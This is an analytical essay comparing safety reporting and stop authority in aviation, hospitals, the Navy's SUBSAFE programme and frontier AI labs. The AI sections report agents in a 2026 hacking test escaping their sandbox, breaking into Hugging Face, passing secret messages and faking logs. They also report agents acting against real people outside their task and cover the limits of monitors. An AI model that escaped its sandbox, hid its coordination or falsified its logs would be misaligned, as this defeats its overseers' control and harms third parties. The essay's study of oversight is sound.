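An incident report adds to what an industry knows about its hazards only if somebody reads it and learns something in time to act. Feedback is information that arrives soon enough, and is specific enough, to change a practice. A capnograph gives an anaesthetist feedback within a few breaths. If a hospital hears in December that last year's death rate was slightly above average, that isn't feedback, because nobody can tell from it which deaths were avoidable or what staff should do differently.

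### What an organisation can count

The ferry company that copied an airline's checklist could count the people hurt on its ships each year. This outcome measure is what the company cares about most, but with eleven injuries a year, it would take a long time to find out whether a new rule about lashing down lorries had helped. (Outcome measures work better where harm is common, as with the infection counts in Michigan.) The company could also count near misses, such as the times a lorry slid and hit nobody, which point to the cause. Or it could measure activity by counting completed checklists. These are the easiest to count, but crews could complete every checklist and lorries could still slide.

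Near misses are useful only if they have the same causes as the accidents. Even then, the number of reports is hard to interpret:

reports = incidents × share that someone notices × share of those that people report

Suppose lorries slide 200 times a year on a company's ships. Crews notice half of the slides and report one in ten of those, so head office gets 10 reports. If head office then promises not to punish anybody and crews start to report four in ten, it gets 40 reports, although the ships are no more dangerous than before. A safety manager learns more from what the reports describe than from how many there are.

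### How aviation collects near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The pilots had misunderstood what an air traffic controller's clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but it had no regular way to warn TWA's.

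The US Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to pass on warnings of this kind. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for it, but the reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish a pilot. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all send reports. Analysts with long experience in aviation, many of them retired pilots or controllers, read the reports, sometimes call the sender for details, and then remove the names. If a report describes a fixable hazard, such as a confusing chart, they alert the FAA or whoever else is responsible. They also publish a newsletter and a database that anyone can search.

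Pilots have a good reason to take part. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days will normally avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA finds out in some other way. The FAA can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

Reporting to the system is voluntary, so analysts can't use the reports to work out how often problems occur. The offer of leniency also probably attracts more reports of rule-breaking than of hazards where no one broke a rule. NASA can't order anyone to fix the problems reported. Flying also became safer for many other reasons over the same decades, so it is hard to say how many accidents the reports prevented.

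Aviation does at least have a way to put lessons from incidents into practice. Macrae and Stewart describe the minimum equipment list, which can run to more than 400 pages and sets out which faults an aircraft can safely fly with, and under what conditions. Regulators decide the core requirements, manufacturers write them up and airlines build them into their procedures. A lesson from one flight can be added to the list and reach every crew that flies the same type of aircraft.

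### Why millions of hospital reports changed little

England's health service was collecting two million incident reports a year. Spending just one hour on each would take roughly 1,200 people working full time, and a serious investigation can take weeks. Cooper's team had identified the main hazards of anaesthesia from only a few hundred incidents.

Hospitals did investigate some incidents in depth, often by a method called root cause analysis. Investigators establish what happened, then keep asking why until they reach something that the organisation could change to stop it happening again. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of morphine:

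1. The nurse typed 50 into the pump instead of 5.0.
2. The pump accepted the number because nobody had set an upper limit.
3. Nobody had set a limit because the hospital owns four models of pump, and no one is responsible for all of them.

An investigator who stops at the first answer will recommend retraining the nurse, while one who reaches the third may recommend buying a single model and locking in the limits, which would also protect patients when other nurses are tired. The method's name is a little misleading, because most accidents have several causes and the "root" is often just where the investigator stopped.

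Hospital investigators had good reasons to stop early. According to Macrae and Stewart, they often had limited expertise, and their investigations could get caught up in the politics of blame. The improvements that followed were not always robust. A ward can arrange retraining cheaply by itself, but replacing the pumps takes money and the agreement of several departments. Staff who expect blame also have reason to leave out details, possibly the ones that would lead investigators to the pumps.

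Even after a good investigation, there may be nobody able to act on the findings. Boeing or Airbus designs the core of an aircraft, coordinates the companies that make the parts and specifies how to maintain the whole aircraft. For some flights by twin-engined aircraft, for example, the same engineer must not do the same job on both engines, in case they repeat a mistake. Macrae and Stewart call such manufacturers systems integrators. Few hospitals have anyone in a similar position.

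Hospital work is also less standardised, which makes incidents harder to recognise. About 20% of surgical procedures start with some equipment missing, so a nurse may see a missing instrument as normal rather than something to report.

### What AI developers must report

AI has public incident databases, private sharing between companies and, since 2025, legal duties to report. The AI Incident Database and a similar monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rely heavily on news stories. They are useful for publicly visible harms, such as a chatbot's dangerous advice or a faked video, but contain much less about what happens in developers' own tests. Their users also have no agreed definition of a near miss.

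Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Its members agreed in 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could give a developer the kind of warning that TWA's pilots never got. But the members share the information in confidence, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether sharing it changes anything.

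The main legal duties differ in scope and speed:

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026 | RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 to take effect in January 2027 | AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
| What developers report | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Serious safety incidents | Serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure |
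| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | The state | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines the four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
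- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines such a risk as one of a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

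Only the clause on deception covers near misses, and it covers few of them. In American aviation, by contrast, NASA's system exists for near misses, and a separate board investigates accidents.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. Members of the public can report incidents through the same portal as the companies, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

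The number of incidents developers have reported is not public, and California exempts the reports from its public-records law. The law's reporting section, as reproduced on the legal research site Counsel Stack, requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce a yearly summary with anonymised, combined information. The first is due on 1 January 2027, and the state's listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows none filed yet. Anonymity will be harder to preserve than in aviation. An unnamed pilot's report could have come from any of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a specific description of an incident might identify the company.

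The law lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. It doesn't mention other developers, who are best placed to check whether they have the same problem. Singer and colleagues say California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### A break-in below the threshold

The law's first public test came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the test environment as a sandbox, an isolated set of computers whose only link to the internet was a service for fetching software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and worked their way to a machine with internet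 access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, reasoning that it might have the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its tests.

At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. No one had died or been injured, and the models were taking part in a test. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an investigation that found the agents (models acting on their own over many steps) had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

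The faked logs make the legal question less clear, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI itself. But the law's deception clause also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The law also did not cover other cases of unauthorised access that Anthropic and Meta disclosed. The chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was "unclear" whether any company was complying.

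OpenAI originally opposed the law but has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, the state announced next steps on mandatory standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

The investigation had some of the weaknesses of hospital root cause analysis. It covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked. They could therefore say much more about what the agents did than about why the company took so long to notice.

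Blame may also discourage reporting. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, who enforces the reporting law, sued OpenAI in November over its security practices. A company that expects a lawsuit will write its reports cautiously. Still, OpenAI's position after the break-in was more like an airline's after a crash than a pilot's when confessing a slip, and few people would argue for immunity. The bigger gap is in reporting smaller events, such as when an engineer notices an agent testing the edges of its sandbox and stops it before it gets anywhere. NASA protects pilots who report and has experts analyze their reports, but no outside body does the same for that engineer.

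The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) handled its own incident more like an airline might. In August it reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, which was outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. By October it had resumed most of the work. It is too early to tell whether the changes will prevent another incident, but AISI clearly got the information in time to change its practice. It also published its account for other testers to use.

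### Disasters that have not happened

AI developers have no outcome data on the harms they worry about most, such as a pandemic started with a model's help or a permanent loss of control over AI. A year without such a disaster may mean that the safeguards work or that the models could not have caused one anyway. Engineers could learn from plane crashes, and doctors from deaths under anaesthesia, but if the first AI disaster is large enough, the feedback will come too late to be of much use.

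Developers therefore depend on tests before release and monitoring afterwards. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand their limits. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which the institute published in December, reports on its tests of frontier models before release. The paper defines an agent as monitorable to the extent that people or systems can catch its undesirable behaviour. It finds that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected when it published a warning in May.

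These results come from tests, and they concern how easily a monitor could miss misbehaviour. They don't show that models in everyday use are misbehaving unseen. But they make every count of AI incidents harder to trust:

incidents detected = incidents × share detected

Suppose a model misbehaves 1,000 times in a million tasks and its developer catches 80% of the cases, or 800. Its successor misbehaves 2,000 times in the same number of tasks, but the developer catches only 40%, again 800. The developer's chart of detected cases shows no change, although misbehaviour has doubled and undetected cases have risen from 200 to 1,200. If the developer caught less than 40%, the chart would show an improvement.

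For this reason, AISI treats its own figures for cheating in tests as lower bounds. It estimated how many cases its monitor missed by checking the monitor against examples of cheating that people had already identified. This check is sensible, but it can't cover kinds of cheating that nobody has recognised yet.

### The advantage that AI has

AI developers, however, could have much better feedback than any hospital. A developer can give the same model the same task a thousand times, with and without a safeguard, and compare the results by the next morning, while a surgeon can't keep repeating an operation on the same patient to test one change. Both groups of runs take place at once, which avoids the problem of secular trends. Developers can also record everything an agent does, whereas hospital investigators often have to rely on what people remember.

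Some of a model's reasoning may be readable, because many models work through a problem in ordinary language before they act. A monitor can search that text for signs of an intention to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a unique opportunity for safety, but warns that it is imperfect and may be fragile. The paper asks developers to consider how their design decisions affect monitorability.

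With enough records, developers can also estimate how much their monitors miss. Suppose one monitor looks only at an agent's actions and another only at its written reasoning. The first flags 80 bad runs, the second flags 60, and 48 runs are on both lists. If the two monitors make their mistakes independently, then:

total bad runs ≈ (80 × 60) ÷ 48 = 100

The monitors have found 92 different runs between them, so about 8 have escaped both. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. The method underestimates the number missed if the monitors tend to miss the same runs, as similar models may.

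The advantage is therefore real for failures that developers can reproduce and recognise, but much smaller for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Logs help only if the agent can't alter them and somebody reads them in time. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, yet Hugging Face found the July intrusion first. English hospitals had the same trouble keeping up with their two million reports. AI developers can use automated readers, but these will help only as far as they can be trusted.

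As of December 2026, developers largely meet the condition for everyday misuse. Users constantly try to get round a model's safeguards, and developers can see many of the attempts and test a fix within days. Developers only partly meet the condition for agents that exceed their instructions, because detection is uneven and developers largely decide what to make public. They do not meet it for models that might conceal their aims, or for catastrophes that have not happened. A dedicated body to collect and analyse near misses would help with agents, and governments and developers could set one up without any scientific advance.

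## Do the people who do the work regard it as theirs?

An engineer who stops an agent from leaving its sandbox has to decide whether to report the incident, often with nobody watching. The decision depends partly on whether the engineer sees reporting as part of doing the job well or as a favour to another department.

Suppose the ferry company adds lashing down lorries to its checklist. Crews regard the rule as theirs if they correct a new colleague who leaves a lorry loose on a night crossing with no manager aboard, and if they would object to head office dropping the rule to save ten minutes in port. They may be enthusiastic, consulted or rewarded without regarding it as theirs. A deckhand may be enthusiastic about the change in March and forget it by August. Head office may ask the crews for comments after it has already decided to adopt the rule. A bonus for every month without an injury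 gives them a reason to lash the lorries, but also a reason not to report a crushed foot.

Enthusiasm, consultation and self-interest can all lead to ownership. Malpractice premiums gave American anaesthetists a financial reason to study their accidents, but they came to regard the resulting rules as part of competent care. We can't tell from this history how much ownership mattered, because nobody forced the same rules on a comparable group of anaesthetists. Intensive care comes closer to a controlled comparison, because England copied most of the content of Michigan's Keystone project but ran it very differently.

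### What happened in Michigan

Keystone began with an invitation in the state hospital association's newsletter. Forty intensive care units signed up, others asked to join as word spread, and the project eventually included 103 units with 85% of the state's intensive care beds. The average rate of bloodstream infections from central lines fell from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter days to 2.3 after three months and 1.4 after eighteen months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero, so at least half the units were reporting no infections. Hospitals supplied their own figures and could have underreported infections. But deaths also fell more in participating hospitals than in others in the region, although the difference was not significant for deaths within 30 days.

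Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining Michigan*, proposed six mechanisms behind the result:

1. Units joined because other units had joined. Once most of the state was taking part, staying out could damage a hospital's reputation.
2. The units became a community. Hundreds of people took part in weekly conference calls at the start, and as many as 500 came to residential workshops, which had a cocktail hour and T-shirts listing every hospital. Local teams gradually took over most of the agenda.
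3. The organisers persuaded clinicians that infections were a problem they could solve. They told the story of Josie King, an 18-month-old who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. They also showed that some units had far fewer infections than others.
4. The tools changed how doctors and nurses worked together. Each unit wrote its own checklist around the five required steps, and a nurse watched the doctor insert the line and could stop the procedure.
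5. Each unit received regular reports of its infection rate alongside anonymous figures for the others. Many put their results on notice boards, and some kept a counter of weeks without an infection.
6. Persuasion had a hard edge. If a unit sent no data, the project leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive, and if the data still didn't come they asked the unit to leave. No hospital withdrew. The leaders also told nurses to call them if a doctor refused to stop. No nurse called, but some used the threat to great effect.

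Professionals often accept rules from peers more readily than rules from managers, and many features of the project made its rules look like the work of peers. The leaders were intensive care clinicians. They insisted on a few essentials and told each unit that its staff knew best what would work there.

But pressure from the centre mattered too. *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement* (Aveling, Martin and colleagues, 2017) argues that the ties between units and the direction from above depended on each other. Goodwill alone tends to give way when people have other demands on their time, but too much direction turns a community back into a hierarchy.

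Two of the five people who worked out this explanation had led the project, so they were partly explaining their own success. Nobody had observed the units while Keystone was running, and the original plan didn't mention several features the theory emphasises, such as the cocktail hour.

### How England's staged start revealed the trend

English units joined Matching Michigan in four groups, so analysts could compare trained units with those still waiting. Each group had two training days. The second covered how to prevent infections, and the analysts checked whether infections fell faster after it.

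The first group of adult units started with an average rate of 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter days. If the training had caused the later fall, groups that joined many months afterwards should also have started at about 3.7. In fact each group started close to the level that the previous one had reached after its training. The analysts also fitted a statistical model, which in simplified form was:

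log(infection rate) = *a* + *b* × months since May 2009 + *c* × months since the unit's second training day

Here *a* sets the starting level, *b* is the trend that all units shared, and *c* is any change in that trend after training. If *b* is −0.05 and *c* is zero, the rate falls by about 5% a month in every unit, trained or not. An effective programme would make *c* negative, so a unit's rate would fall faster after its staff were trained. The analysts found no faster fall after training, although the average rate fell 60% during the programme.

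The waiting units were an imperfect comparison group, though. They knew their turn was coming, the programme's materials were on a public website, and some staff may have tried harder to make a good start. The programme could have helped units before they joined, and the comparison would have missed this benefit.

English units chose their own methods for counting infections, which could also have affected the result. When reviewers rechecked the records of 177 patients at a sample of English units, they agreed with the unit's own judgement in 94% of cases. But the units differed about eightfold in how often they tested patients' blood, and a unit that rarely tests will find few infections. In 2011 England set up a body to create a standardised national system for counting infections. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports that system's results from 2017 onwards.

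### Did ownership make the difference?

Many English clinicians saw Matching Michigan as a government programme, even though its leaders included a former president of the European intensive care society and a former head of the British critical care nurses' association. One consultant told Dixon-Woods and colleagues that the programme "was dumped on top of us from above", and would have preferred to get the same content from a professional society. Someone in another unit crossed out the title on the programme's file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". Units rarely heard from one another after the training days, because few people joined the conference calls and online seminars.

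The researchers visited 17 units that took part in Matching Michigan and called one of them transformed. That unit had tried to reduce infections before and failed. Its staff thought they were doing reasonably well until the new figures showed a high infection rate. A young consultant then built a team of doctors and nurses, and had nurses watch both consultants and junior doctors insert lines. Staff described Matching Michigan as the first such programme that belonged to the unit, and infections fell to zero.

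In the five units where the programme boosted existing efforts, local leaders who already wanted the change often used the programme to press reluctant colleagues, because they could tell them that good practice was now compulsory. In the 11 units that changed little, the people in charge of the programme were often unconvinced by it. One nurse said that after hospital executives sent emails asking why the unit hadn't submitted its data, staff went back to ticking boxes and lost interest in how doctors inserted the lines.

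The argument that ownership explains which units changed is partly circular. The researchers classified units mainly by how far staff credited the programme for what they did, rather than by how well the units followed the steps or how many infections they had. Staff who felt that the programme was theirs would naturally give it more credit.

Staff can also regard a practice as theirs without feeling that way about the programme that promotes it. In most of the units, including the two that took no part in Matching Michigan, staff washed their hands, cleaned the skin with chlorhexidine and used full drapes. Many who dismissed the programme thought they had already solved the problem, and some were right. Others relied on low infection counts that they hadn't collected carefully enough to justify their confidence. Professional pride can therefore lead people to keep up a good practice, or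 to believe that they have nothing to learn.

Comparing the two countries, and then the English units with one another, helps to separate the possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Did Michigan and England differ? | Did the English units differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Government sponsor | Yes | No |
| Steps already familiar | Yes | Somewhat |
| Little contact between units | Yes | Little |
| Locally chosen measurement | Yes | Yes, in quality |
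| Room for improvement | Yes, Michigan started much higher | Yes |
| Commitment of senior staff | Unknown | Yes |

The sponsor and the lack of contact were much the same for all 17 units, so they can't explain why one unit transformed itself and 11 barely changed. Commitment could explain it, and Dixon-Woods and colleagues consider agreement among senior doctors and nurses perhaps the most important influence on a unit's response. But the transformed unit also had credible data and many infections left to prevent. The lower starting rate and the familiar steps are at least as plausible an explanation for the difference between the two countries as weak ownership, because a programme can't add much where people have already made most of the gains.

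English infection rates may have fallen because of measures that staff disliked. Hospitals had to report bloodstream infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, from 2001. Inspectors gained new powers in 2006, and from 2009 some hospitals could lose income if they failed to show they were following the rules. By the time Matching Michigan began, the English infection rate was half what Michigan's had been at the start of its own programme. Nobody can say how much of the fall the government's campaign caused, because infection rates had been dropping steeply since the 1990s. Still, the fall counts against the idea that a practice only works if the people who carry it out regard it as theirs.

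A British lung cancer project tested something closer to ownership in a randomised trial. A chest physician led it, and its backers included the Royal College of Physicians, a professional body. Thirty hospital teams visited one another in pairs, discussed each other's weaknesses and wrote their own improvement plans. This was much of what Matching Michigan had lacked. But on most measures in the national audit, the teams improved no more than the control group. The exception was the proportion of patients receiving active treatment for their cancer, which rose by 5.2%, against 1.2% in the control group.

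The lung cancer teams chose different targets, whereas every Keystone unit worked on one problem with the same five well-tested steps. Ownership probably helps most where people already know what works and the difficulty is getting everyone to do it every time. In AI, restricting access to a model's weights fits that description much better than working out whether a model has hidden aims.

### Are AI researchers a profession?

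Doctors and nurses belong to professions that exist outside any one hospital. Each profession has common training, a code of conduct, and a licensing body that can stop members from practising. Members also owe patients duties that an employer can't cancel. AI researchers have some of this, but not much.

Many researchers at frontier developers studied machine learning or a related subject, read the same papers and meet at the same conferences. But researchers need no licence or other qualification, and they can reach a senior post without any training in safety. The Association for Computing Machinery, an international computing society, has a code of ethics under which computing professionals should report signs of risk and may sometimes need to blow the whistle. Nobody has to join the society, and its heaviest penalty for ignoring the code is expulsion. The United States had a licensing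 exam for software engineers, but its organisers dropped it in 2019 because so few people took it.

AI researchers most resemble a profession in their loyalty to something beyond their employer. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. About half signed anonymously, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), which suggests they didn't expect their colleagues' support to protect them.

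American anaesthetists follow much the same monitoring standards when they change hospitals, because the standards belong to their specialty. Anthropic and OpenAI have different safety frameworks, and each company's management can rewrite its own, as Anthropic's has done repeatedly. Staff may have a large part in writing these frameworks, but they are company policies, and researchers have no common standard to appeal to if a company weakens its framework.

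A licensing body might not improve matters much. Ontario's nurses had one but still recorded debriefs that never happened. A fixed syllabus for AI safety would also go out of date quickly. A profession could add a standard that doesn't depend on the employer, and colleagues elsewhere who would support someone for keeping to it.

### Legal protection for staff who speak up

AI employees have no professional body behind them, so they depend more on the law. But whistleblower laws usually protect only people who report that their employer has broken the law, and much of what worries AI researchers breaks no law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed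 down after press coverage, but the law had offered him little help.

California's Senate Bill 53 filled part of this gap in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing a protected employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to directors and officers at least every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

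The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It applies only when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate, not to journalists or outside evaluators. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

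The European Union's general whistleblower rules were due to cover breaches of its AI Act from August 2026. That month, the US Congress was still considering proposals for federal whistleblower protection, and Sayidali and colleagues were urging it to widen them. They also described how hard it is to prove retaliation. In January of that year, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch that she considered risky. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

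### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni are the first two names on the 2025 paper that urged developers to keep their models' reasoning readable.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company gave no further details.

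The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in online posts. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He answered that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models monitorable and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers warned in the letter that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety.

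The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company has good reasons to control sensitive information, especially after agents have broken into another firm, and employees can break a reasonable rule with good motives. But a company can also use such a rule as a pretext, and OpenAI has not said what the three disclosed or to whom.

Either way, the employer investigated the case, judged it and announced the result. A hospital can also dismiss a doctor, but a medical regulator can separately decide whether the doctor behaved properly, and other hospitals will take notice of its decision. The three researchers had no equivalent body. If their colleagues can't tell what OpenAI counts as helping an evaluator and what it counts as breaching a policy, their safest course is to tell evaluators less. That would weaken their sense that the work is theirs, even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

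### Isn't everyone there already worried about safety?

Some people would answer that AI developers hardly need a profession because their staff already care about safety. Many joined because they thought AI was dangerous and wanted to make it safer. Some have given up money and jobs for their beliefs, a greater sacrifice than anyone asked of intensive care staff in Michigan. On this view, developers start with the commitment that Keystone had to build through workshops and T-shirts.

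People who worry about a hazard are more likely to look for it, and the monitorability paper had authors from several competing companies, much as Keystone brought together staff from different hospitals. But people can care about an outcome without holding themselves to a practice. Doctors in England wanted patients to avoid infection, yet one junior doctor told Dixon-Woods and colleagues of putting in central lines wearing "just a pair of gloves" because the consultant did it that way and allowed no other. Two AI researchers may be equally afraid of a catastrophe and still disagree about whether to delay a release for another week of tests. One may think the tests are essential, while the other may want to skip them out of the same fear, believing that a delay would hand the lead to a less careful company.

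The people who take a safety problem seriously may also work in a different department from the people who can prevent it. Before Keystone, infection specialists in Michigan saw central-line infections as a serious problem, while the clinicians who put in the lines were more inclined to play them down. Dixon-Woods and colleagues explain that people whose job title doesn't mention infection control tend to leave it to others, and that one careless person can undo everyone else's work. Keystone made the doctors and nurses at the bedside responsible for prevention.

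Frontier developers need their specialist safety teams because testing whether a model will deceive people or help them with weapons takes rare skills. But other engineers may treat safety as the safety team's job. An engineer who gives an agent broader permissions to get a product working can create a hazard that the safety team never hears about. Senate Bill 53 may reinforce this division by protecting mainly the employees whose job is to manage catastrophic risk.

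In Keystone, infection specialists counted the infections independently, and the clinicians shared responsibility for reducing them. An AI developer could do something similar by having its safety team measure how often agents exceed their permissions and send each engineering team its own figures every month, alongside anonymous figures for the other teams. A large developer has enough teams to keep the comparison anonymous.

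As of December 2026, frontier developers partly meet the condition of professional ownership. Many safety researchers clearly regard the work as theirs, and some have defended it even when doing so harmed them personally. But they lack a common standard or an independent body to back them. Much less public evidence exists about the engineers who train models and build products. The developers' published frameworks can't provide it, since few engineers may have read even an excellent framework. An outsider with access to staff could find out more by asking engineers outside the safety team which checks applied to the last thing they released, what hazard each check was for, and when they last corrected a colleague who had skipped one.

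## Can safety staff stop the work?

An engineer may regard a safety check as part of doing the job well but have no way to delay a release that skips it. Stop authority is the recognised power of a person or unit to halt work on safety grounds. Nurses in Michigan's Keystone project had this authority and could stop a doctor who missed a step.

Organisations can easily grant this power on paper. The ferry company's rules might let the mate, the officer in charge of the car deck, refuse to sail until the crew has lashed down every lorry. Nobody minds a delay on a quiet Tuesday, but the mate only finds out whether head office will support a refusal when it would hold up 900 passengers on the Friday before a holiday, with another ship waiting for the berth.

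### Production pressure

Production pressure is the pull of schedules, budgets and rivals on people who also have to keep the work safe. It can lead them to take risks without anyone ordering a shortcut. In principle, the mate should hold the ship when:

*p* × *L* > *D*

Here *p* is the chance that sailing now will lead to an accident, *L* is what the accident would cost, and *D* is the cost of the delay. Suppose the delay costs £20,000, an accident would cost £5 million, and the chance of an accident is 1 in 50. The expected loss from sailing now is £100,000, so the mate should clearly wait. But in 49 cases out of 50 the ship would have sailed without an accident, and the mate will seem to have wasted £20,000. Head office sees the cost of every delay but almost never has evidence that a delay prevented an accident. After three such delays, most mates would want to be surer before calling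 a fourth.

The US Navy submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, with 129 people aboard. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), the officer in charge of the technical requirements for submarine safety described the probable cause to Congress. The Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. At its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship. About 14% of those were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine. The Navy believes that at least one gave way and flooded the engine room.

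### SUBSAFE and its record

The Navy immediately restricted how deep its submarines could dive and created SUBSAFE within two months. The programme certifies that a submarine will keep water out and can get back to the surface if something fails. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and the reactor.

Three separate branches of the Navy's engineering command share the work. Programme managers handle cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the standards and decides on exceptions, and a safety office audits everyone involved, including contractors and headquarters. Certification depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as a signed weld record or a test result, so the Navy can't certify even a perfect weld if the shipyard loses the record.

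Sullivan told Congress that between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes, or one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Scorpion had never received SUBSAFE certification. According to NAVSEA, the engineering command that runs the programme, the Navy has still never lost a certified submarine.

The comparison makes SUBSAFE look somewhat better than it should, because most of the 16 losses happened before 1946, when submarines were much more primitive. From 1946 through the sinking of the Thresher, the Navy lost three submarines, or about one every six years. Counting the Scorpion, it lost four in 57 years. If the risk had never changed and the four losses had happened at random, there would still be about an 8% chance that no more than one happened in the last 40 of those years. The Navy also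 started the programme because of a loss, which makes the preceding period look worse. *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* (Cox, 2018) points out that the total also depends on how one counts, since some submarines sank in shipyards and others returned to service after salvage.

The Scorpion's history is also disputed. Sullivan said the evidence indicated that SUBSAFE would not have prevented its loss. According to an account printed in the Congressional Record (1999), the Scorpion had received a reduced overhaul, and its valves leaked so badly that it could dive to only 300 feet, 200 feet less than the SUBSAFE restrictions allowed. If that is right, the Navy was still putting off safety work on some submarines five years after the Thresher sank. SUBSAFE probably reduced losses, but we can't tell from the record by how much.

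### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, during the launch of the space shuttle Columbia, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers refused. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven people aboard. In *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam, and compared the shuttle programme with SUBSAFE.

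| | SUBSAFE | Space shuttle in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controlled technical requirements and exceptions? | An authority separate from programme management | The shuttle programme |
| Who paid the safety staff? | The Navy, largely protected from programme budgets | Largely the shuttle programme |
| Who had to prove what? | The people doing the work had to prove that the submarine was safe | Worried engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger |

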